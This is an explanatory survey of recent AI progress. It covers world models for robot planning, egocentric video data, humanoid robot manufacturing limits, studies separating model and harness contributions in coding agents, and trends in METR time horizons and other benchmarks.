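The robot placed a box more often than it grasped one, which is odd because it has to grasp a box before placing it. For pick-and-place, the researchers supplied pictures of two intermediate stages as well as the final goal, which probably helped. Luck also matters with so few trials. The researchers also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well. The results are impressive for a robot in a new room, but a person had done some of the planning.

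The comparison with Octo can't isolate the contribution of the million hours of video, because the two systems also choose their actions differently. A comparison with Cosmos, a video generator that Assran and colleagues adapted to the same robot data, is more informative about LeCun's case against predicting pixels. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each action, while V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds and considered ten times as many candidates. For a pick-and-place task of 18 actions, Cosmos would therefore spend over an hour planning and V-JEPA 2 about five minutes. In the same lab, Cosmos never completed the task, while V-JEPA 2 succeeded in 80% of trials with the cup and 50% with the box.

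Planning with V-JEPA 2 was about 150 times faster per candidate action than with Cosmos. Some of that difference must come from size, since Cosmos has 7 billion parameters and V-JEPA 2's predictor has 300 million. The survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) cites later work that attributes JEPA models' success at planning to the combination of abstract prediction and training on actions, and not to passive video alone.

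### Robot results from 2026

*Slot-JEPA* (2026) achieved the highest success rate of 2026 for this kind of planning. It divides its description of a scene by object instead of by patches of the image. Across four types of task in a test environment called REALM, it succeeded 86.1% of the time, compared with 35.2% for V-JEPA 2.1, an updated version of V-JEPA 2. Replacing only the predictor in V-JEPA 2.1, without changing how the model represents the scene, raised its success rate to 58.3%, which is nearly half of the total gain. This is encouraging for world models because it suggests that their design was limiting them, as well as their data. These figures can't be compared with those from the two labs because the tasks were different.

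Results on physical robots were less consistent. *VLA-JEPA* (2026) combines a JEPA world model with a vision-language-action model, a type of robot controller usually built on a language model that accepts images. VLA-JEPA and π0.5, a vision-language-action model from the startup Physical Intelligence, each picked up bananas in about half of ten trials. Both failed another test, in which π0.5 drove straight into a shelf, while VLA-JEPA approached the target from behind the shelf and lifted its gripper higher.

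After a failed grasp, VLA-JEPA opened its gripper and tried again, while π0.5 did not. The robot recordings contained no second attempts, but VLA-JEPA had also trained on videos of people, who often fumble and retry. The VLA-JEPA paper suggests that the model could already grasp and learned from the videos when to try again. This is a small but clear example of useful transfer from human video to a robot.

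Definitions of success also vary. *RoboJEPA* (2026) tests a physical robot arm that is given only a picture of the final result as its goal. It counts a pick-and-place attempt as successful if the object ends up in the right position, no matter how many times the robot drops it on the way. A robot could therefore score well on this test and still be a poor choice for handling breakable objects such as dishes.

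### The shortage of data about actions

Language models could start from text that people had already put on the internet. Hoque, Huang and colleagues (2025) observe in *EgoDex* that no internet-sized collection exists for skilled work with the hands. People had no reason to upload, for example, the position of every finger while folding a shirt. Companies can record people steering robots by remote control, but each hour of data takes an hour of a robot's and an operator's time.

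First-person video from headsets and glasses could be a way around this, because people can record it while doing things they would do anyway. Hoque and colleagues at Apple used the company's Vision Pro headset to record 829 hours of people doing 194 tasks, from tying shoelaces to folding laundry. The headset also tracked every joint of both hands. Ordinary video lacks this tracking data, which lets a developer treat human hand movements as examples of actions for a robot hand.

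Later collections are larger. *Not All Actions Are Equal* (2026) lists EgoVerse, with 1,362 hours across 1,965 tasks, and EgoScale, with over 20,000 hours. *EgoScale* (2026) reports that more human video gave steady gains both in predicting human hand movements and in controlling robot hands with many joints. *Not All Actions Are Equal* describes the trend as log-linear, which means that each doubling of the data adds about the same amount to robot performance:

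performance = *A* + *B* × log(hours of video)

A rise from 10,000 to 20,000 hours then helps as much as a rise from 1,000 to 2,000. Getting from 20,000 hours to a million would take between five and six more doublings. If each doubling added three percentage points to a success rate (an invented figure), the whole increase would add about 17 points. A company can use a trend like this to estimate how much additional recording will help when it plans, but each further doubling costs more than the last.

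Developers could collect much more, since even 20,000 hours is tiny next to the amount of video without hand tracking that people upload to YouTube. The number of people who wear headsets or smart glasses will affect how quickly first-person recordings accumulate. Extended reality could therefore contribute to AI progress as a source of data even if it never becomes a popular way to use AI. It is less certain how far the trend will extend, because video doesn't record how hard a hand is gripping and a robot's fingers differ from a person's. At some point developers may still need data from the robots themselves.

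### Factories and parts

Even if better software let robots do most manual work, someone would still have to build each robot. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Production had been doubling every six months, but from a tiny base, and most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing.

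The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor lift a heavy limb. A typical humanoid needs six of one kind, planetary reducers, and the world makes about 3 million of those a year. That is enough for 500,000 humanoids if no other industry gets any. At the recent pace, humanoid production would reach this limit after five doublings, or two and a half years. More agile hands would make the shortage worse. Tesla's current Optimus robot has about 50 motorized joints in each hand, and Denain and Rivière think hands this complex could triple the number of reducers a robot needs. But good software can sometimes make up for simple hardware. Physical Intelligence, for example, has done precise work with basic grippers.

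Manufacturers can expand the supply of reducers, since making them doesn't require the extreme precision of chipmaking. A new factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in Western countries, though converting a car plant in the United States can take under a year. Making 10 million humanoids a year would require about as much floor space as 20 of Tesla's largest factories.

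Denain and Rivière consider how fast humanoid production could grow if demand suddenly became enormous at the end of 2027. They think the industry could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible. Billions of people do physical work, so even the higher figure would replace only a small share of that work each year. The estimate assumes that people manage the expansion and leaves out robots that help build more robots, which could speed up the expansion later.

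The limit would affect simpler machines less. Each year manufacturers already make about 570,000 robotic arms and 33 million wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners, and better software could make some of these more useful without any new factories. But a slow rollout of humanoids would also slow data collection, because working robots are one of the best sources of the recordings that robot models lack.

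## Experiments that separate the model from the software around it

The product view predicts that AI systems can keep improving while the models inside them stay the same. Researchers can test this by running one model in several harnesses and several models in one harness. Most of these experiments use coding agents, because software can check whether an agent succeeded.

### What a harness does during a coding task

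Suppose a user reports that a calendar program crashes on February 29. The harness writes a prompt containing the report, general instructions and a list of tools. The model outputs a line of text, such as a command to search the program for "February". The harness recognizes the command, runs it and adds the result to the next prompt. The model then outputs commands to open a file, change a line and run the program's tests, and the harness carries out each in turn.

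The work rarely goes this smoothly. As Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, point out, the harness also decides how to handle a garbled answer, whether to retry a failed command, what to cut when the record of the work grows too long, and when to stop. They write the model's choice of its next action *a* as

*a*ₜ ~ *π*(· | *c*(*s*ₜ))

Here *s*ₜ is everything that has happened up to step *t*, *c* is the harness's selection from it, and *π* is the model, which gives each possible action a probability. The model receives only this selection, so if the harness drops an error message at step 10, the model can't use it at step 40, however capable it is.

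*Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), by the AI testing organization METR, describes how much harness designs vary. In the simplest, ReAct, the model takes an action, sees the result and repeats. In Triframe, before every action, one copy of the model suggests a strategy, several copies propose actions, and others rate the proposals. The harness carries out only the highest-rated one. OpenAI's Codex is close to ReAct. Anthropic's Claude Code lets the main agent start helper agents to search files or plan.

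### Whether models make harness parts unnecessary

Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues (2024), in *The shift from models to compound AI systems*, argued that the best results were increasingly coming from systems with several parts. The AIhub version of the essay defines a compound AI system as one that uses multiple interacting components to handle a task, such as repeated model calls, a document retriever, or outside tools. A coding agent fits this definition. They saw no clear end to model improvement, so the essay supports the product view's claim that software adds a lot, but not its claim that models have levelled off.

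The opposing argument goes back to Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which argued that general methods that exploit growing computation win in the long run. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) explains that, for harnesses, this would mean a capable enough model would work out useful procedures for itself, and procedures supplied by a developer would stop helping. This has already happened with step-by-step reasoning. In 2023 Davidson and colleagues listed it as a prompting technique, but GPT-5 does it without being asked.

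*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) found some support for the argument in machine learning engineering. Adding structure to a plain coding-agent session, such as a search tree of possible solutions or a division of labor between planners and workers, helped strong models little and often made them worse. The paper hypothesizes that this is because developers now train models on coding-agent work, which teaches them what to try next, how to recover from a failed step and when a result is good enough.

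Both arguments can be right about the same feature at different times. *AI System to Model Innovation*, from CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, treats new ideas in compound systems as early signs of what leading models will later do. On that account, work on harnesses is real progress, but the model eventually takes over what the harness did.

Some functions may be harder for a model to take over. According to *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026), a model that can carry out every step of a harness may still be unable to represent the whole computation. Similarly, someone who knows the multiplication table may need paper to multiply two ten-digit numbers. The researchers trained their own models from scratch and tested them on nested parentheses and the puzzle game Sokoban, so the results show that the limit can arise, but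 not how often it affects leading models.

Zhang and colleagues also doubt that better models will make harnesses unnecessary. They note that as Anthropic's models improved, the company redesigned parts of Claude Code instead of removing them. But one of the cases they collected suggests that removing parts can help. When the software company Vercel cut an agent's tools from 15 to 2 without changing the model, the agent's success rate rose from 80% to 100%.

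### What a harness is worth in training compute

Compute-equivalent gain can measure how much a harness adds by expressing the improvement as extra training compute. Davidson and colleagues give LATS as one example. It belongs to a class of agent harnesses that let a model delegate parts of a task to copies of itself, keep notes and learn from its mistakes. On HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming problems, LATS improved performance more than a tenfold increase in training compute would.

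LATS needed about 80 times as much computation for each problem to achieve that gain. Another technique, in which a second model rates 100 candidate solutions and submits the best, improved scores on a mathematics benchmark more than a 26-fold increase in training compute would, but it cost 200 times as much to run. Developers pay for training once, but they pay to run the model every time someone uses it, so an expensive harness makes more sense for a few hard problems than for many routine questions.

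These estimates come from models from 2023 or earlier, and Davidson and colleagues didn't know how the gains would change as models grew, though they noticed that prompting for step-by-step reasoning typically helps bigger models more. If a harness adds more to a better model, part of the gain comes from the combination, and researchers have to vary both the model and the harness to measure that part.

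### Five studies with different answers

Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold*, used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of students and the difficulty of exam questions together. Here the students are coding agents and the questions are the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Each task is a real issue from an open-source project, and an agent solves it if its change to the code passes hidden tests. The probability of success *P* follows

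log [*P* / (1 − *P*)] = *m* + *h* + *d* − *b*

where *m* is the model's contribution, *h* is the harness's, and *b* is the difficulty of the task. The term *d* belongs to the pairing and is positive when a model does better in a harness than the two separate contributions would predict.

Bulut then calculated how much of the variance in ability (the average squared distance from the mean) came from each part. Across 166 public runs, the model accounted for 53%, the harness for 38% and the pairing for 9%. But 93 of the 111 models appeared in only one harness. If a model always runs in the same harness, nobody can tell how much of its performance is due to the harness.

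Bulut therefore repeated the analysis on 35 runs in which every model had at least two harnesses and every harness had at least two models. This attributed 81% to the model, 14% to the harness and 5% to their pairing. The intervals are wide because there were only ten models and ten harnesses, running from 54% to 93% for the model, 2% to 39% for the harness and 2% to 14% for the pairing. A better-connected set of 143 runs on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where agents work through a computer's command line, gave 88% for the model, 8% for the harness and 4% for the pairing. In both cases developers had chosen which combinations to submit, so the shares describe the leaderboards and don't establish cause and effect.

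In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) chose the combinations of model and harness themselves. They ran eight models on 54 benchmarks, testing each model in a shared harness called Terminus-2 and in its own company's harness. After adjusting for benchmark difficulty, they found a gap of 0.451 between the best and worst model, 5.2 times the gap of 0.087 between the best and worst harness.

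*DeltaScience* (2026) found the harness more important than the model. It tested 11 combinations of model and harness on 65 scientific problems, such as designing molecules and reconstructing the boundary of a fusion plasma. The model HY4 scored 27.3 out of 100 in a harness called CodeBuddy and 38.3 in one called DSH, a gain of 11.0 points with a 95% interval from 6.7 to 15.4. Replacing HY4 with another model within either harness changed the score by only 5.1 to 6.0 points.

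Part of HY4's gain came from running out of time less often, but it still scored 8.6 points higher in DSH when the researchers excluded runs that had timed out. Another part came from 11 tasks that required specialized chemistry tools, on which HY4 scored zero in CodeBuddy and an average of 12.7 in DSH. Those tasks account for about 2 points of the 11-point gain, so most of it must have come from other tasks.

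Two papers at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning add to the disagreement. *How good is your harness?* found that on Terminal-Bench 2.0, one of the benchmarks that Bulut analyzed, picking the best harness improved results about as much as picking the best model. Vats and Golev, in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. For each model, success rates differed by 0 to 8 percentage points between harnesses, and chance could explain all but the largest difference. But the number of tokens per solved task differed by up to a factor of 40.

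### How the choice of models affects the result

Much of the disagreement comes from which models the researchers compared. Take two models and two harnesses with these scores:

| | Harness 1 | Harness 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 50 |
| Model B | 50 | 60 |

Changing the harness adds 10 points and so does changing the model, so each accounts for half of the variance. Now replace model A with a much weaker model that scores 10 and 20. The harness still adds exactly 10 points to each model. But the models now average 15 and 55, which puts each of them 20 points from the overall mean, while each harness is only 5 points from it. The harness's share of the variance becomes

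5² / (20² + 5²) = 25 / 425 ≈ 6%

The second harness is as useful as before. Its share fell only because the models became less alike.

*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) includes real scores of this kind from Terminal-Bench 2.0:

| | Terminus-2 | Terminus-Kira |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.9% | 74.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.5% | 74.8% |

By the same calculation, the harness accounts for about 84% of the variance here, and the model and the pairing account for about 8% each. Bulut found nearly the reverse on the same benchmark, because the 55 models on the leaderboard differed far more than these two models do.

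Zhang and colleagues went further and chose three models because they had similar scores on a coding leaderboard. They tested them on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified in three harnesses of their own:

| | Minimal harness | Improved harness | Full harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

The minimal harness doesn't retry failed commands or shorten the record of the work. The full one does both, and it also checks each step, looks for repeated actions and can return to an earlier state. The variance between harnesses was 7.8 times the variance between models, which is unsurprising because the models were similar and the harnesses were very different. Zhang and colleagues limit their claim to long tasks and models of comparable ability. Shi and colleagues tested a wider range of models, from GPT-5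 nano to Claude Opus 4.6, but used only fully developed harnesses.

A good harness doesn't close a large gap between models. *Meta-Harness* (2026) used an automatic search to design harnesses for Terminal-Bench 2.0. With Opus 4.6, the resulting harness scored 76.4%, slightly above the 74.7% of Terminus-Kira, a hand-designed harness. With the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, the search produced the leaderboard's best agent for that model, but it scored 37.6%. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) also concludes that the harness alone can't explain results on this benchmark.

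Shares of variance also make large differences look larger, because variance is calculated from squared differences. In Bulut's analysis of Terminal-Bench, the variance between models was 11 times the variance between harnesses, but a typical difference between models was about 3.3 times a typical difference between harnesses. Someone who wants the best harness also cares more about the top score than the overall spread. If nine harnesses score 50 and a tenth scores 70, the variance is modest, but switching to the tenth gains 20 points. This may partly explain why *How good is your harness?* reached a different conclusion from the same benchmark.

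The time limit and the choice of harness also affect scores. *Benchmarks as Software* reports that moving an OpenAI model from Codex to Terminus-2 lowered its score by up to 29.9 points on a corrected version of Terminal-Bench. A longer time limit for each task closed the gap, so the drop was mostly due to a lack of time.

Zhang and colleagues cite a gain of 9.5 points for Opus 4.5 on the benchmark SWE-bench Pro when it ran in Claude Code instead of a standard harness. METR found no such advantage when it compared Claude Code with the simple ReAct loop. When it repeatedly resampled its results, Claude Code had the longer time horizon in 50.7% of the samples, about what chance would produce. For GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5% of the samples. Developers designed both products for users who check in on the work. METR's tests run with no user present, but GPT-5 in Codex still ended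 many runs by offering further help.

### Whether stronger models depend less on the harness

If models take over what harnesses do, stronger models should be less sensitive to the harness they run in. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models in seven harnesses on 274 work tasks, such as cleaning sales data. Models with higher average scores did vary less across harnesses (rank correlation −0.76). Qwen3.8-27B, one of the two weakest models, scored 65.1 in one harness and 25.9 in another. The other nine models each had a gap of 5.0 to 9.5 points between their best and worst harnesses.

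However, those scores give partial credit. When Yao and colleagues counted only fully completed tasks, the success rate of the strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, still varied by 9 percentage points, and GLM-5.3's varied by 13.5. Strong models seem to get most of a task right in any harness, but the harness still affects whether they complete it.

The harness mattered more on 26 further tasks that involved images or other non-text data. Kimi-K3 scored 28.1 on these in Codex and 72.7 in a harness called OpenClaw. The set is small, but it suggests that a poor result with images can come from the harness as well as the model's vision.

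In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) predicted before collecting any data that the leading models would be less sensitive to the choice of harness, but the results contradicted this. On the harder of two sets of questions for general assistants, Claude Opus 4.7's score varied by 28 points across three harnesses, and it gained the most of the Claude models from the more structured ones. GPT-5.5's score varied by only 6 points. The 28-point gap excludes attempts affected by a software fault, and it falls to 14 if those attempts are included and errors count as wrong answers. Starace also ran every model with its reasoning mode off, partly to save money, so a harness with a separate planning step may have done some of the reasoning that these models would normally do themselves.

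In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), only one of three models, Inkling, was clearly sensitive to the harness. It scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower in Pi, which has special tools for reading, searching and editing files, than in two other harnesses. One of those, mini-swe-agent, gives the model only a command line. More elaborate software can evidently make a model perform worse, as Vercel found.

A harness can also change how a model approaches a problem. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) looked at CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce the results of published research. Opus 4.5 opened images 3% of the time in Claude Code and 62% of the time in a harness called CORE-Agent. Agents that found the cause of an error and fixed it succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 68% for those that rewrote the code from scratch. Agents fixed the cause directly in 82% of cases with Codex and 49% with CORE-Agent.

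Such effects make it hard to say which model is best. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) estimated how consistent the rankings on existing benchmarks would be if someone repeated the tests under similar conditions, on a scale from 0 to 1. Rankings of complete agents scored 0.94 to 0.99, but rankings of the models inside them scored 0.15 to 0.84. Even an unlimited supply of similar tasks would raise the model scores by at most about 0.10, because much of the uncertainty comes from testing each model in too few harnesses.

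### Differences in cost

A harness that doesn't raise a model's score may still make the same work much cheaper. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) recorded the cost and accuracy of 21,730 attempts by nine models on nine benchmarks in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analyzed data for 18 models from that leaderboard and found that, in the strongest cases, switching to a harness designed for the benchmark gave the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. They estimate that better algorithms cut the cost of a fixed level of performance about tenfold a year, so a hundredfold saving equals roughly two years of that progress.

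After adjusting for price and benchmark, Gundlach and colleagues also found that harnesses explained more of the variation in performance than models did. Adjusting for price favors harnesses, because stronger models usually cost more, so the adjustment also removes part of the difference between models. Many of the harnesses also ran on only one benchmark, and the researchers warn that these harnesses may not work as well on other tasks.

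### Separating growth over time

The share of variance that harnesses explain at one date can't show how much of AI's improvement came from software. If every developer adopted the same new harness in the same month and every agent gained 15 points, differences between harnesses would explain none of the variance, even though the harness caused the entire gain. Harnesses can also vary widely without improving from year to year. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that their data cover too short a period to show whether harnesses have improved.

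Measuring growth requires old and new models in old and new harnesses. With invented scores, the four combinations might look like this:

| | 2024 harness | 2026 harness |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 model | 20 | 35 |
| 2026 model | 50 | 75 |

The total gain is 55 points. If the harness changes first, it adds 15 points and the model then adds 40. If the model changes first, it adds 30 and the harness then adds 25. The harness therefore contributes between 15 and 25 points, because 10 points of the gain appear only when both are new.

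Existing studies fill in parts of such a table. Starace cites an earlier estimate that the 2024 model Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified when its testers made little effort to get the most out of it and 62.2% when they made a lot. The best run in Bulut's collection, which goes up to September 2026, scored 79.2%. Better use of an old model therefore closed nearly two-thirds of the gap between 33% and 79.2%. This probably overstates what harnesses have added over time, because 33% was a low starting point even for 2024.

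Bulut's data also include a comparison with a nearly constant harness. The reported scores in mini-swe-agent were 52.8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 69.6% for Gemini 3 Pro, released about nine months later. Bulut left both runs out of the main analysis because their task-by-task records were faulty, and the harness may have changed slightly between them. Even so, a gain of about 17 points with such simple software is hard to explain without a better model.

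Other experiments show how much software can add to an unchanged model. In *Self-Harness* (2026), automatic revisions to the harness raised GLM-5's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 46.1% to 57.0% and that of the smaller Qwen3.5-35B-A3B from 18.0% to 36.7%. GLM-5 gained less on SWE-bench Verified, improving from 48.5% to 50.0% on tasks that the researchers had kept out of the revision process. A first round of revisions may also fix the easiest problems. Gundlach and colleagues think developers may soon settle on the best available designs and progress may then slow, but they expect harnesses to stay at least as important as they are now.

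The model's contribution is becoming harder to separate from the software's. Gundlach and colleagues point out that Anthropic can train Claude inside Claude Code and adjust the harness to suit the model, so both improve together. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) describes strong models that write harnesses for weaker ones, and predicts that better models will design better harnesses. Such a gain counts as progress in the product layer, but it depends on a language model that can write the software. If language models leveled off, the harnesses they write would probably improve more slowly too.

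## Benchmark trends and what extrapolating them predicts

People who expect the next gains to come from products or other modalities usually assume that language models have leveled off or soon will. Benchmark trends can show whether the models have leveled off yet, but only for the kinds of work that benchmarks cover.

### Whether language models have leveled off

METR calibrates its time horizons by timing paid specialists on software tasks. The figures below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), except those for Claude Opus 4.6, which come from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), and those for Claude Mythos Preview, which come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

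| Model | Date | 50% time horizon | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | May 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

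The time horizon grew about 200-fold in the three years from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6. METR estimated a doubling time of 196 days for models since 2019, 131 days for those since 2023, and 89 days for those since 2024.

METR updated its measurements on November 20, 2026, using a new set of tasks that includes much longer ones (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites reporting by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks AI can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. That is about a tenfold increase each year.

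The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks on one scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, first appeared in September 2024. According to Epoch AI, the top score has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason this way. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra 166 points. That is 16 more than GPT-5, which OpenAI had released a little over a year earlier, so the index shows no slowdown.

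Scores on *Humanity's Last Exam*, a very hard test with questions from many disciplines, have also risen steeply. When Phan and colleagues introduced it in January 2025, the best model got 8% right. Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. Fable could use tools, so part of the gain may come from the product layer, but tools alone are unlikely to explain a ninefold rise.

Progress seems to have sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in the index, METR's horizons and a set of mathematics benchmarks, but not in a programming benchmark called WeirdML. The data fitted best with separate trend lines for reasoning models and other models, with the line for reasoning models two to three times as steep. But reasoning models may not be the whole cause, because another Epoch AI analysis dated the index's acceleration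 to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model came out.

AI's help with AI research may now be speeding up progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that capabilities at Anthropic had improved about twice as fast over the past year as over the year before. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), METR would not be surprised by a factor anywhere from 1.3 to 3, and guesses that AI causes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

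Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The change looks smaller in public scores. The top score among Anthropic's public models rose about 13 index points between the end of October 2024 and the end of October 2025, and Claude Fable 5.1 was about 17 points above that by the fall of 2026. Anthropic's unreleased models may have improved faster.

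These measures all favor well-defined problems, so METR's November update added tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse on them. The models designed AI evaluations, but METR's staff judged none of them useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Because this is the first measurement, it can't show whether models are getting better at such tasks. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the organization expects of an employee.

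*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the benchmark trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. Naam estimated from index scores that the best model on September 1, 2026 had a horizon of 26.7 hours at an 80% success rate. This was 133 times OpenAI's figure for its internal work and 177 times Google's, which implies real horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. For a fairer comparison, Naam also used the benchmark estimates for the companies' own models, which lowered the ratios to 33 and 41. OpenAI's internal horizon grew between June and October, but much more slowly than the benchmark trend predicted.

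Some of that gap may come from requests that nobody could have fulfilled, but a factor of 33 is large. Language models are clearly still improving on tasks with definite answers. They are much less capable at everyday work than the headline horizons suggest, and the few months of data on that work point to slower improvement.

### How METR compared different fields

In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, published in July 2025, the researchers extended the measure beyond software. They modeled a model's probability of success *P* on a task as

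*P* = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *σ*(*β* × log₂(*h* / *t*)), where *σ*(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task and *h* is the model's time horizon. The slope *β* measures how much harder tasks become as they get longer, and *c* is the chance of guessing the right answer. When *t* equals *h*, the logarithm is zero and *σ* is one half. On a test with four answer choices, *c* is 0.25, so a model gets 62.5% of questions at its time horizon right, because it knows half the answers and correctly guesses a quarter of the rest.

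On METR's software tasks, *β* averages about 0.6. A model with a one-hour horizon should succeed on 77% of 15-minute tasks, 35% of two-hour tasks and 14% of eight-hour tasks. Its horizon at 80% success would be 12 minutes. These success rates are averages over many tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks close to GPT-5's horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

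For the comparison, METR drew mainly on published scores from nine benchmarks. Where a benchmark reported separate results for easy and hard questions, the researchers could estimate both *h* and *β*. Where it gave only an overall score, they assumed *β* was 0.6 and looked for the horizon that would produce that score. This second method is less reliable, especially for a model that gets nearly everything right or nearly everything wrong. For Tesla's driving software, METR used a different method, based on how long the software runs between failures.

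| Field | Examples of tests | Result in early 2025 | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software and reasoning | METR's own tasks, LiveCodeBench, mathematics contests, graduate-level science | Horizons of 50 to over 200 minutes | Doubling every 2 to 6 months |
| Visual computer use | OSWorld, WebArena | Horizons 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Self-driving | Tesla's driving software | Not directly comparable | About 0.6 doublings a year |
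| Video questions | Video-MME | Over half right on hour-long videos | Horizon not meaningful |

Performance that doubles 0.6 times a year improves by about half annually, while performance that doubles every four months improves eightfold in a year. Computer use was far behind software but seemed to be improving about as fast. If software's time horizon was 100 minutes and computer use's was 50 times shorter, computer use was at two minutes, which might be enough to change a setting or rename a few files.

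Poor visual perception explains only part of that gap. OSWorld gives the model screenshots, and its developers traced 75% of failures to inaccurate mouse clicks. But WebArena can supply a web page's underlying code instead of a screenshot, and horizons on it were about as short.

The measure fails for video because longer videos are not much harder. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67.4% on videos of half an hour to an hour. Extrapolating that trend puts its time horizon above 1,000 minutes, which would suggest that a fairly weak model could do 17 hours of human work. The error is treating the length of the video as the length of the task. Someone who wants to know the color of a car in a film can skip to the right scene, so the question takes about as many steps in a long film as in a short one.

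To check whether irrelevant footage was hiding an effect of video length, METR ran GPT-4o mini on 3,000 questions from a benchmark that records how much of each video a viewer needs to see. Doubling the relevant footage lowered the success rate by less than one percentage point, and the true effect could have been zero. The price of a freelance programming job was also a poor guide to its difficulty, since OpenAI's o1 did not do significantly worse on expensive jobs than on cheap ones.

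### Turning a gap into a lag

If two fields improve at the same rate, it is easy to convert the gap between them into time:

lag = *T* × log₂(*G*)

*T* is the doubling time and *G* is the ratio of the horizons. A 50-fold gap is about 5.6 doublings, so at four months per doubling the lag is about 23 months. METR likewise put computer use about two years behind software. With a 23-month lag, computer use would reach software's March 2025 horizon in about February 2027.

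The answer depends more on the doubling time than on the exact size of the gap:

| Doubling time | 40-fold gap | 50-fold gap | 100-fold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 16 months | 17 months | 19 months |
| 4 months | 21 months | 23 months | 27 months |
| 7 months | 37 months | 40 months | 47 months |

METR's own estimates of the doubling time therefore allow any date from the summer of 2026 to early 2029.

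The formula also treats every doubling as equally hard, which seems to be wrong. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming a straight-line relationship. Tasks that take people two minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30, so going from three minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Going from two minutes to 100 takes 5.6 doublings, and nearly four of them come before 30 minutes, where progress is easier. If the same is true of computer use, which Fithian didn't study, it should reach software's old level sooner than the formula predicts.

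Checking the prediction is difficult because the test has changed. METR used the original OSWorld, where people completed 72.36% of the tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports results on the newer OSWorld 2.0, where GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes a task and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. Astra's score doesn't establish human-level performance, because the human figure comes from the original test. The minutes measure how long the model worked, so they aren't time horizons, which are based on how long tasks take a person.

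METR's formula still gives a rough estimate of the horizon. If *β* is 0.6 and the tasks are about equally long, a score of 72.6% implies a horizon about three times the length of a task. Astra would then have passed a 100-minute horizon ahead of schedule if a typical OSWorld 2.0 task takes a person more than about 33 minutes. The models' long running times hint that the tasks are substantial, but running time is a poor guide to how long a person would need, because GPT-5 was slower than people at some computer tasks, as Khoja and Hiscott (2025) note in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*.

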